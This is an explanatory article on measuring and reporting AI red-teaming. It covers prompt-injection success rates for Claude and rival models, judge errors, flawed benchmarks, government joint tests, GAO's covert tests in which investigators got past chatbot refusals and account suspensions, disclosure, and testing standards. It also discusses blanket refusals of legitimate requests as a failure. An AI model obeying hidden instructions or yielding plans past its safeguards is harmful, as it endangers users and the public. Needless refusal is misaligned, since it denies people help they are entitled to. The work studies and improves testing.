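A buyer cannot rank these models from their makers' own reports. The type of task alone can greatly change the success rate. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against it in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios for this test, as it did for a later model, the last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios. The safeguards would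 then have made the difference in only three scenarios, too few to show how well they work in general.

Comparisons are more informative when one organisation tests several models in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and some rival models on 1,130 attacks written by Gray Swan's contestants. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
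|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the rivals, so they cannot explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also warned that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't directly comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model. The other comparisons are reasonable for this set of attacks, but they don't show how each model would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

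In a test from the same report, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Of these 8,000 attempts, 0.56% succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 33%. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, it would have succeeded at least once in about 67% of the scenarios, so its successes must have clustered in a few weak ones. In a similar test of computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios.

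The right rate for the bank to use depends on the attacker. A fraudster who sends one letter to each of 10,000 customers will succeed in proportion to the rate per attempt. If the fraudster can keep sending letters to the same customer until one works, the chance of success is closer to the rate per scenario.

One version of a model can look safer than another by one of the two rates and less safe by the other. In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 6.21% without it, but they broke seven of the 14 scenarios with thinking and nine without it. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 that scans incoming material for hidden instructions, the coding attacker's success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. These differences may well be due to chance,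 but a company that published only one rate could choose the more flattering one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

In competitions, the attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues divide 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts, for an overall rate of 3.2%. But contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to send an attack to the judge, and they sent only 67,634. Counting just those attacks would raise the rate to 12.8%.

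The contestants also chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names and most models attracted a similar number of people. Most models ran with extended thinking off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on. This could have raised or lowered Gemini's attack success rate, because in Anthropic's tests thinking made Opus 4.8 harder to attack when it wrote code and easier to attack when it browsed the web. The gap between Gemini's 8.5% and Opus 4.5's 0.5% is probably too large for such differences to explain, but smaller gaps in the competition's ranking may be poor evidence of which model is harder to attack.

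Attack success rates are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because its recent models got nearly perfect scores. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 33.6% within ten attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the newer one. The difference doesn't measure Anthropic's progress, because the two benchmarks use different attacks. Anthropic also ran the older Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark, so that model can be compared with Opus 5.

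### When the judge makes mistakes

Two tests can use the same goals and the same number of attempts and still give misleading rates if the judge makes more mistakes with one model than with another. Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of answers that really meet the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those answers that it correctly counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the remaining answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will therefore be, on average,

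TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet one appears to have a rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. With 1,000 answers from each system, the figures work out like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the judge counts, out of 500 | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
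| Harmless answers the judge counts, out of 500 | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Answers the judge gets right | 800 | 800 |

Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method. Testers can then rearrange the formula to recover the true rate, α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems. They must first estimate TPR and FPR by having people check a sample of each model's answers. The correction becomes unreliable if the judge counts harmless answers as successes almost as often as harmful ones.

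False alarms distort the measured success rate most when a model rarely fails. If the true rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured rate will be nearly 6%, and most of the apparent successes will be harmless answers. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless answers, and an attack counted as successful when any of its 392 answers was flagged, a model that never failed would have a measured success rate of 98%.

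There is evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the model being tested. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed one of the jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' comparison, noticed that their judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as compliance, which rarely happened with other models. The choice of judge also changed which of two models appeared safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

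Judges' errors can also differ between attack methods. Some jailbreaks add meaningless strings of characters to a request, and the model may respond by making things up. Mei and colleagues found that common judges sometimes count these answers as successes. When they do, the method looks more effective than it is, even if the same judge scores every method.

### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

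The requests in a test can be as misleading as the judge. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. When they tried each request once on each model without a jailbreak, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates could mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were harmless.

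Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. One, in the adult content category, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared each of the ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

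Many of the requests asked whether the model could help with a campaign but named no candidate or issue. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published, another model, Llama 3, often gave generic advice or asked for more details. It refused the one request that clearly broke the rules, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

People could disagree about whether to count the seven borderline requests, and the success rate depends on that choice. A model that complied with all ten requests would have a success rate of 10% if only the clear violation counted and 80% if the borderline requests counted too. The bank's test would have the same problem if it included customers who only asked whether refunds were possible.

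Badly chosen requests also undermine comparisons between types of harm. If testers write subtle requests for refunds and crude ones for account details, the bank's assistant might promise refunds in 10% of tests and reveal account details in only 1%, even if it is no better at protecting account details. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test designers rarely try to make different categories equally difficult. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets of requests came from real conversations, because the rates would then measure how often each failure happens in actual use.

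Using identical requests doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a supplier trains its next model on the bank's test requests, the model may score better without being any safer on new requests. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different requests. To compare the assistant in English and Welsh, the bank needs requests that sound natural in each language and one definition of a promise for both.

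### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

An international network of government AI institutes has run joint exercises to find out how much the details of a test affect its results. The first took place in late 2024 and used tests of ability rather than attacks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the US, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same set of school mathematics problems and the same set of reading questions. Their scores differed on both:

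| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The difference in mathematics was surprising because Singapore and the US had given the model the same worked examples. When the institutes compared their code and records, they found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. Correcting these differences brought Singapore's score close to the US score.

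The reading scores differed because the institutes chose to prompt the model differently. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic instructions. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the institutes had different estimands, because the US team measured what the model could do with careful prompting and the others measured what it did with little help. Two red teams could likewise end up measuring different things if they put different amounts of effort into their attacks.

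The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents. The network published its results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives them in full. In one half of the exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, some contained hidden instructions, and others were innocent requests that the agent could mishandle by leaking private information.

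Two AI judges and human reviewers assessed the results. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though they were stricter in Mandarin. They were more lenient, for example, when an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The judges' errors differed by language, so anyone using these judges to compare safety across languages would have the problem in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.

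The humans' own scores were also hard to interpret. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing an innocent request, or by being unable to complete the task. An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. One agent did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about private information. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

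Seah and colleagues also noticed that the agents in the third exercise scored much lower than the models in the previous one, which tested conversations. They suggest that agents may be harder to make safe, but acknowledge that the two exercises used different models and covered different topics. Each agent attempted each task once per language, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

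In the other half of the exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions, or doubling the limit on text processed and produced, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made little difference. More randomness reduced the success rate of one of the models, though the report's analysis and summary are inconsistent about which. On the easier benchmark, the models solved about half of the 79 challenges on some of their ten attempts but not on others, so their scores would depend heavily on whether one success was enough to count a challenge as solved.

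The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one challenge gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. On the easier benchmark, a search of the records found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models could still have solved these challenges in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores, and not necessarily by the same amount. In a red-team exercise, the same kind of fault would make the target look safer than it is. If the bank's upload page were broken, every attack hidden in a letter would fail, and these failures would be wrongly counted as the assistant resisting the attacks.

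## What happens to findings after the test

An attack can keep working after testers have measured how often it succeeds. When a tester gets a bank's AI assistant to promise a refund, the bank still has to confirm the failure, decide how serious it is, find someone who can fix it, check the fix and tell the people who need to know. A finding can get lost or misdirected at any of these steps.

### Confirming and ranking a failure

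The tester sends her transcript to the engineers, who repeat the conversation on the same version of the assistant. Language models generate text partly at random, so the failure may not recur. Suppose the failure is a promise that the assistant makes 12% of the time. An engineer who repeats the conversation five times has a 53% chance of seeing no promise (0.88^5) and may close the report as a false alarm. With 50 repeats, the engineer would almost certainly see one.

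The opposite mistake is to treat one alarming output as a measure of how often the assistant fails. A manager who reads the transcript may tell the board that the assistant "promises refunds", as if it did so for everyone. If six of the 50 repeats produce a promise, the bank has learned that this conversation leads to one about 12% of the time, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 24%. It still doesn't know how many customers would have such a conversation.

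The bank then has to decide what to fix first. It should rank findings by who would be hurt, how badly and how often, and it should write down those rules before anyone sees a transcript, so that shock value doesn't decide the order. Suppose the testers also got the assistant to write an obscene poem about the chief executive. The poem would get more attention than the refund promise, but if the assistant makes 50 of those promises a month over fees of £25, the bank must pay out £1,250 a month or argue with 50 customers. Giving one customer another's balance could be worse than the poem or the refund promises, even if it happens once a year.

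### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Severity is especially hard to judge when the same answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, security teams use port scanners to find open entry points on a network so they can close them, but criminals use the same programs to break in. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, addresses this by giving each conversation two scores.

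Graders first score what the user asked for, using only the prompt, because a dangerous answer could make an innocent question look malicious and a harmless answer could do the reverse. They then read the answer and score how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation of a harmful program must still write it and find a victim, while someone who gets a working program only has to find a victim.

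The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so a tool provided in three harmless-looking pieces still counts as a tool. They also disregard cover stories.

These cases would be hard to tell apart with only one score. If testers scored only the request, a model that answered a criminal with vague generalities would get the same score as one that wrote the criminal's program. Helping a developer would also score the same as helping a burglar if testers scored only the answer.

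In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

These figures come from a simpler test than the one Scale recommends. Each prompt was a single message, so the test could not detect a model delivering a tool in pieces over several messages. Scale also advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use models that way. The AI judge may have misjudged some models more often than others. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Scale checks for this separately by writing prompts on the same topic in four ways and testing whether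 the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if readers decide that models need expert testing. That is a reason to be careful with the 44% figure. The argument for two scores depends much less on trusting Scale, because anyone can test it on a few examples.

The bank shouldn't copy Scale's severity levels, though. Scale treats an answer as less serious when the user meant no harm, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. Scale's view suits a scanner, which does damage only if the user misuses it. The Microsoft view suits a refund promise, which causes the same dispute whether the customer tricked the assistant or simply asked, and far more customers simply ask. The bank should therefore rate the finding as more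 serious if an innocent question produces the promise.

### Fixing the fault

The bank now needs to give the finding to an owner who has the authority to act on it. Because two of the testers were security specialists, the bank might send it to the security team, which looks after servers and passwords. That team can't retrain the supplier's model and may not be allowed to change the assistant's instructions, so the finding would stay unresolved. The team that runs the assistant could, for example, have it pass every refund request to staff. The supplier could work on the model's tendency to give way under pressure.

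The owner's quickest fix is to block the words in the transcript. A filter that catches "I promise to refund your fee" would stop this example but let through "you won't need to worry about that charge". The underlying fault is that the assistant says things a reasonable customer would take as a commitment to pay. To fix that, the engineers need many varied examples of such replies. They can have a language model write requests likely to produce them, as OpenAI did with its testers' findings on DALL-E 3.

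Another quick fix is to make the assistant refuse to discuss fees at all. The attack success rate would fall to zero, but a customer who wanted to know why the bank had charged him £25 would get no help. If the bank judges the owner only by the attack success rate, it rewards blanket refusals like this. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The bank could do the same by asking the assistant 200 ordinary questions about fees before and after the fix and comparing how many it answers properly.

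The retest should use the same judge and number of attempts as the original test. If a conversation that used to work 12% of the time now fails 50 times in a row, the fix has almost certainly changed something, because without a fix that would happen in only about 1 in 600 retests. But if the conversation had worked only 2% of the time, 50 failures in a row would happen 36% of the time without any fix, so conversations that rarely worked need longer retests.

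Repeating the old conversation also can't show whether the engineers have fixed more than that one example. The testers need wordings that the engineers haven't seen, and time to adapt their attacks to the new safeguard. The safeguard may have introduced a new vulnerability, as the repairs to Multics did. The bank should keep the old attacks too and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model, in case the fault comes back.

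### How organisations block findings

All this assumes the bank wants to know about its faults. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, looked at what happens when an organisation would rather not know. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They found the first participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The group included companies' own testers, contractors, engineers who tested as a second job and five university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience. The first two interviews were used to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

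Three of these themes describe how organisations weaken red-teaming. Ren and colleagues call the first resistance. Eleven participants said red-teaming often began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delayed launch. One contractor said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the defenders, known as the "blue team", win.

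Another contractor's team tested weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The managers were at first pleased with the team's work, because they thought its made-up weather disasters might attract attention on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said. The flaw lay in the system's design, and the defenders had no means of fixing it. The managers perhaps could have acted on the finding, but they stopped the test instead.

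The researchers call aiming for the legal minimum "mediocracy". One outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and tried to make a chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in its industry, because that was enough to avoid the regulators' attention. At a company like that, a tester who finds a harm that isn't on the list may struggle to get anyone to address it.

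Inertia also affects what testers look for. A university researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it in the ways the developers expect. The outside expert's manager assumed that the engineers had already fixed any attack documented online, which a retest is supposed to check, and told him to use his imagination.

The testers often had little power to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who reviewed disturbing material. One tester said her company had gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers saw as less likely to quit. People in such a weak position will find it hard to insist on delaying a launch.

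Some organisations behaved better. One company developing an AI therapist had a human counsellor follow up when a tester showed signs of distress.

The study can't show how common any of this is, even in China, because it covered only seventeen people, some of whom recruited others. It also includes only the testers' accounts, not their managers'. It is still useful because it shows how a valid finding can lead to no action. Singh and colleagues' interviews, published by the research institute Data & Society, point to some of the same gaps, including late access for outsiders and uncertainty about how to test on behalf of ordinary users. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

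Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development and studying users before deciding which harms to look for. Earlier testing would make fixes cheaper, giving managers less reason to resist them. But testing early would help less if the manager responsible for the launch also decided which findings counted. The bank's testers should be able to report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

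### What a usable report contains

A report has to tell readers enough to judge the finding and see what the organisation did about it. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six industry exercises and drew up a bank of questions for organisers. Before the exercise, organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what threat they have in mind, what would count as success and who is on the team. They should then record the testers' instructions, resources and access. Afterwards they should say who can read the results, what they are withholding and why, how they plan to reduce the risks, who is responsible for that and how they will check that the changes worked.

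Here is how the bank might answer the main questions about its refund finding:

| Part of the report | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The assistant as of 3 March, with the supplier's model and the reply filter switched on |
| Attacker | A call-centre worker with a customer's access and one evening |
| Result | A promise in 6 of 50 repeats of one conversation, as judged by two people |
| Harm | A dispute over a fee of about £25 |
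| Owner and fix | The head of the assistant team, who now has refund requests passed to staff |
| Retest | No promises in 50 repeats or in 100 new wordings; proper answers to 196 of 200 ordinary fee questions |
| Withheld | The exact conversation, until the supplier has improved its model |

If the bank left out the last three entries, readers would know that the assistant had failed but not whether it still does.

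*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is more detailed but has a narrower purpose. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, with examples of excellent reporting. The criteria fall into six categories: the threat, how the test works, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what its results are compared with and what the developer concludes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because developers' reports often give outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. They intend it as a checklist for developers and a way for others to assess reports, and they expect to revise it.

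The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, so parts of it don't suit a red team that changes tactics as it goes. The question bank is more useful for following up a finding, and STREAM for explaining a measurement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares STREAM with three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before STREAM, so any gaps in them don't show that developers ignored it. The paper argues for more detailed public reporting because it would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. A developer could still meet every STREAM criterion while reporting a poor test, but readers would have a better chance of noticing.

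### The covert tests of four chatbots

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios and ran each test once.

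Covert testing has an advantage over most red-teaming because the testers face the same protections as any other customer. These protections include account bans, which OpenAI had waived for UK AISI's testers. GAO's covert investigators triggered safeguards such as refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, and got round them using common techniques.

The tests are strong evidence that a determined person could get such a plan out of these products in spring 2026. To judge how worrying that is, a reader would need to know several other things:

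| What a reader needs to know | What GAO and ABC News report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and settings produced each result | GAO redacted information about the models and did not match results to chatbots | One product may offer several models |
| How many attempts the investigators made | One test per chatbot, each taking less than 12 hours | A single test can include many messages and more than one account |
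| How skilled they were | They used common techniques; GAO notes that the time needed could depend on the user's experience | A beginner might take much longer or give up |
| What they could have done without AI | The information wasn't new, but the chatbots turned it into plans in hours rather than weeks or months | The added risk is the difference the chatbot makes |
| Who checked the plans | Investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts | A convincing plan can contain a mistake that would make it fail |
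| Whether the attacks still work | The companies say they have improved their models and safeguards since | The results describe the products as they were in the spring |

The comparison with doing the work without AI matters most. If a chatbot cuts months of planning to a few hours, it could help people who would otherwise have given up. The best way to measure the time saved would be to give similar people the same task, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine, and have experts mark the plans without knowing who wrote them.

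Four successes in four tests also shouldn't be reported as a "100% success rate". Even if GAO had drawn its tests at random from all such attempts, four successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as 47%. But GAO deliberately chose four of the most widely used chatbots.

GAO withheld specific results to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request. Leaving out which chatbot produced which plan also kept readers from ranking the four. Any ranking would have been worthless, because GAO tested each chatbot only once and used two different scenarios. But withholding the results also means the public can't check the companies' statements that their safeguards have improved. GAO could test those statements by repeating the exercise.

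### How much to publish

GAO had to balance two aims that often conflict. Publishing a finding in full lets outsiders check it and customers protect themselves. It also pressures the developer to act, which might have helped the testers whose managers wanted the defenders to win. Other developers benefit too, because an attack that breaks a robust model often works on other models.

One argument for withholding an attack is that anyone could copy it without the skill to invent it, and use it on products whose makers haven't yet heard of the problem. For some kinds of misuse, the model's answer is itself dangerous and would remain so after the developer fixed the model.

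The usual compromise for ordinary software is to report the flaw privately and publish after the fix. OpenAI's policy for security flaws in its systems follows this pattern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, then confirms the flaw and works out how severe it is. It asks the person who found the flaw to keep the details private while it works on a fix. This approach is harder to apply to a jailbreak, which may never have a complete fix, so waiting for one could mean never publishing. With an open-weight model, the developer also can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

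But the dangerous details are often separate from the ones readers need. A buyer wants to know which version failed, how many attempts it took, who judged the result and whether a fix has survived a retest, but doesn't need the exact wording and the model's answer, which an attacker wants. The bank can publish its table without printing the conversation. Sometimes a skilled attacker could work out the rest from even a general description. A delay is then reasonable, but an independent expert should see the full details so that someone outside the organisation can catch mistakes.

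Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's approach is to show this material to outside evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions. How much the public learns then depends on what the evaluators' agreements allow them to publish.

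### What outside assessors may publish

Until recently, some of these agreements let the developer block publication of an assessor's findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, did publish their work.

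In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to terms that give assessors more control. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's and cannot veto its reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the research laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce describes its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

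| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests and records |
| Who controls the conclusions | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Transluce |
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
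| Whether the assessor can say that removals mattered | Yes | Yes |
| Who else gets the full version | Anthropic refused to give it to a committee of British MPs | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such terms can mean in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than red-teaming a model, but the same problems arise. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

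The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the MPs either the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR's conclusions are still worth more than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and could tell readers that much of it was missing from the published version. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence is where a second opinion is needed most, and no other outsider can now give one. Readers of a red-team report with the same redactions might learn that a safeguard had failed but have none of the information they would need to judge how easily it failed.

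Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If it finds a serious fault in one, the board's safety committee will hear about it, but the public won't. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce is taking no payment for the work.

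OpenAI's other assessors have their own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six staff and the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say those limits are too tight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction also matters for findings, because employees can tell an assessor which known problems nobody has fixed.

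OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is fair to the developer and safer for users, provided it has an end date. Without one, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by being slow to fix the fault.

Both sets of terms improve on the 2025 contracts because they let an assessor say publicly that redactions affected its conclusions, and so warn readers that a short report may leave out problems it found. Anthropic offers wider access, while OpenAI has promised that Transluce's full findings will go to a board committee that can question the company's managers. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026, so it is too soon to know how much OpenAI will ask them to remove.

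## What existing standards fix and what they leave open

METR and Transluce work under contracts with individual companies, and the next evaluator may get different terms. A testing standard can set terms in advance for everyone who follows it. Its *specificity* is how much it fixes beforehand about how a test is run, scored and reported. A standard can be strict about one part of a test and leave another open, so it helps to look at eight parts separately.

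| What a standard can fix | A loose rule for the bank | A strict rule for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Consider likely attackers | Test against a customer with one evening and no technical training |
| Target and access | Test a representative version | Test the assistant with the reply filter on, then with it off |
| Testers | Use competent people | Use three people with two years' experience, none of them bank staff |
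| Time | Allow enough time | Allow 20 business days |
| Attack method | Use up-to-date techniques | Send these 2,000 questions, once each |
| Scoring | Decide what counts as a promise | Have two lawyers apply this written definition |
| Pass mark | Launch if the risk is acceptable | Launch only if at most 1% of attempts produce a promise |
| Reporting | Keep records | Publish every finding, with the number of attempts |

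Some of the most exact numbers in existing standards are only recommendations, while some legally binding requirements are worded very generally.

### Where each standard is strict

Three sets of rules cover most of these parts: China's national standard for generative AI services, the EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, and the EU's rules for staged attacks on banks. The bank rules show what a regulator specified after years of experience with red-teaming, though they aren't about AI.

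The last column of the table below has selected points from four other documents: a planned international standard from ISO and IEC, a manual from OWASP (a foundation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities), a standard for outside evaluators called AEF-1, and a US government framework for testing whether models can hack.

| | China's standard | EU code of practice | EU tests of banks | Others |
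|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 31 risks, but no attacker | Four named risks; the company writes the scenarios | Outside experts identify likely attackers for each bank | US framework: hacking ability |
| Target and access | The model's unfiltered output | The version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Live systems, in secret | OWASP: models, applications and agents |
| Testers | Not set | Indicative qualifications; outside evaluators in most cases | Minimum experience, references and insurance | AEF-1: conflicts of interest |
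| Time | Not set | 20 business days, as an example | At least 12 weeks of active testing | US order: a preview before release |
| Attack method | Questions sampled from a prepared bank | "State-of-the-art" techniques | The testers' choice, within an agreed plan | OWASP: eight phases of work |
| Scoring | Share of answers free of all 31 risks | Must be valid and reproducible | Whether testers reach agreed objectives | OWASP: reproducible findings |
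| Pass mark | 90% safe answers, plus two limits on refusals | The company sets its own | None | US framework: not public |
| Reporting | The company keeps records | A report to the EU's AI Office | Reports from attackers and defenders, and a repair plan | ISO/IEC: planned guidance |

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, would be strict only in the last row.

### China's fixed test

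China's standard comes closest to a complete set of testing instructions. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET translated it in May 2026. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as "GB/T" indicates, but its introduction lists official registration and testing among its uses.

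An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting people to overthrow the state to spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those that provide medical or financial information.

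The company then prepares three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples from each.

| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might produce harmful content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks, on both checks |
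| The model should refuse | 500, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model should answer | 500, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

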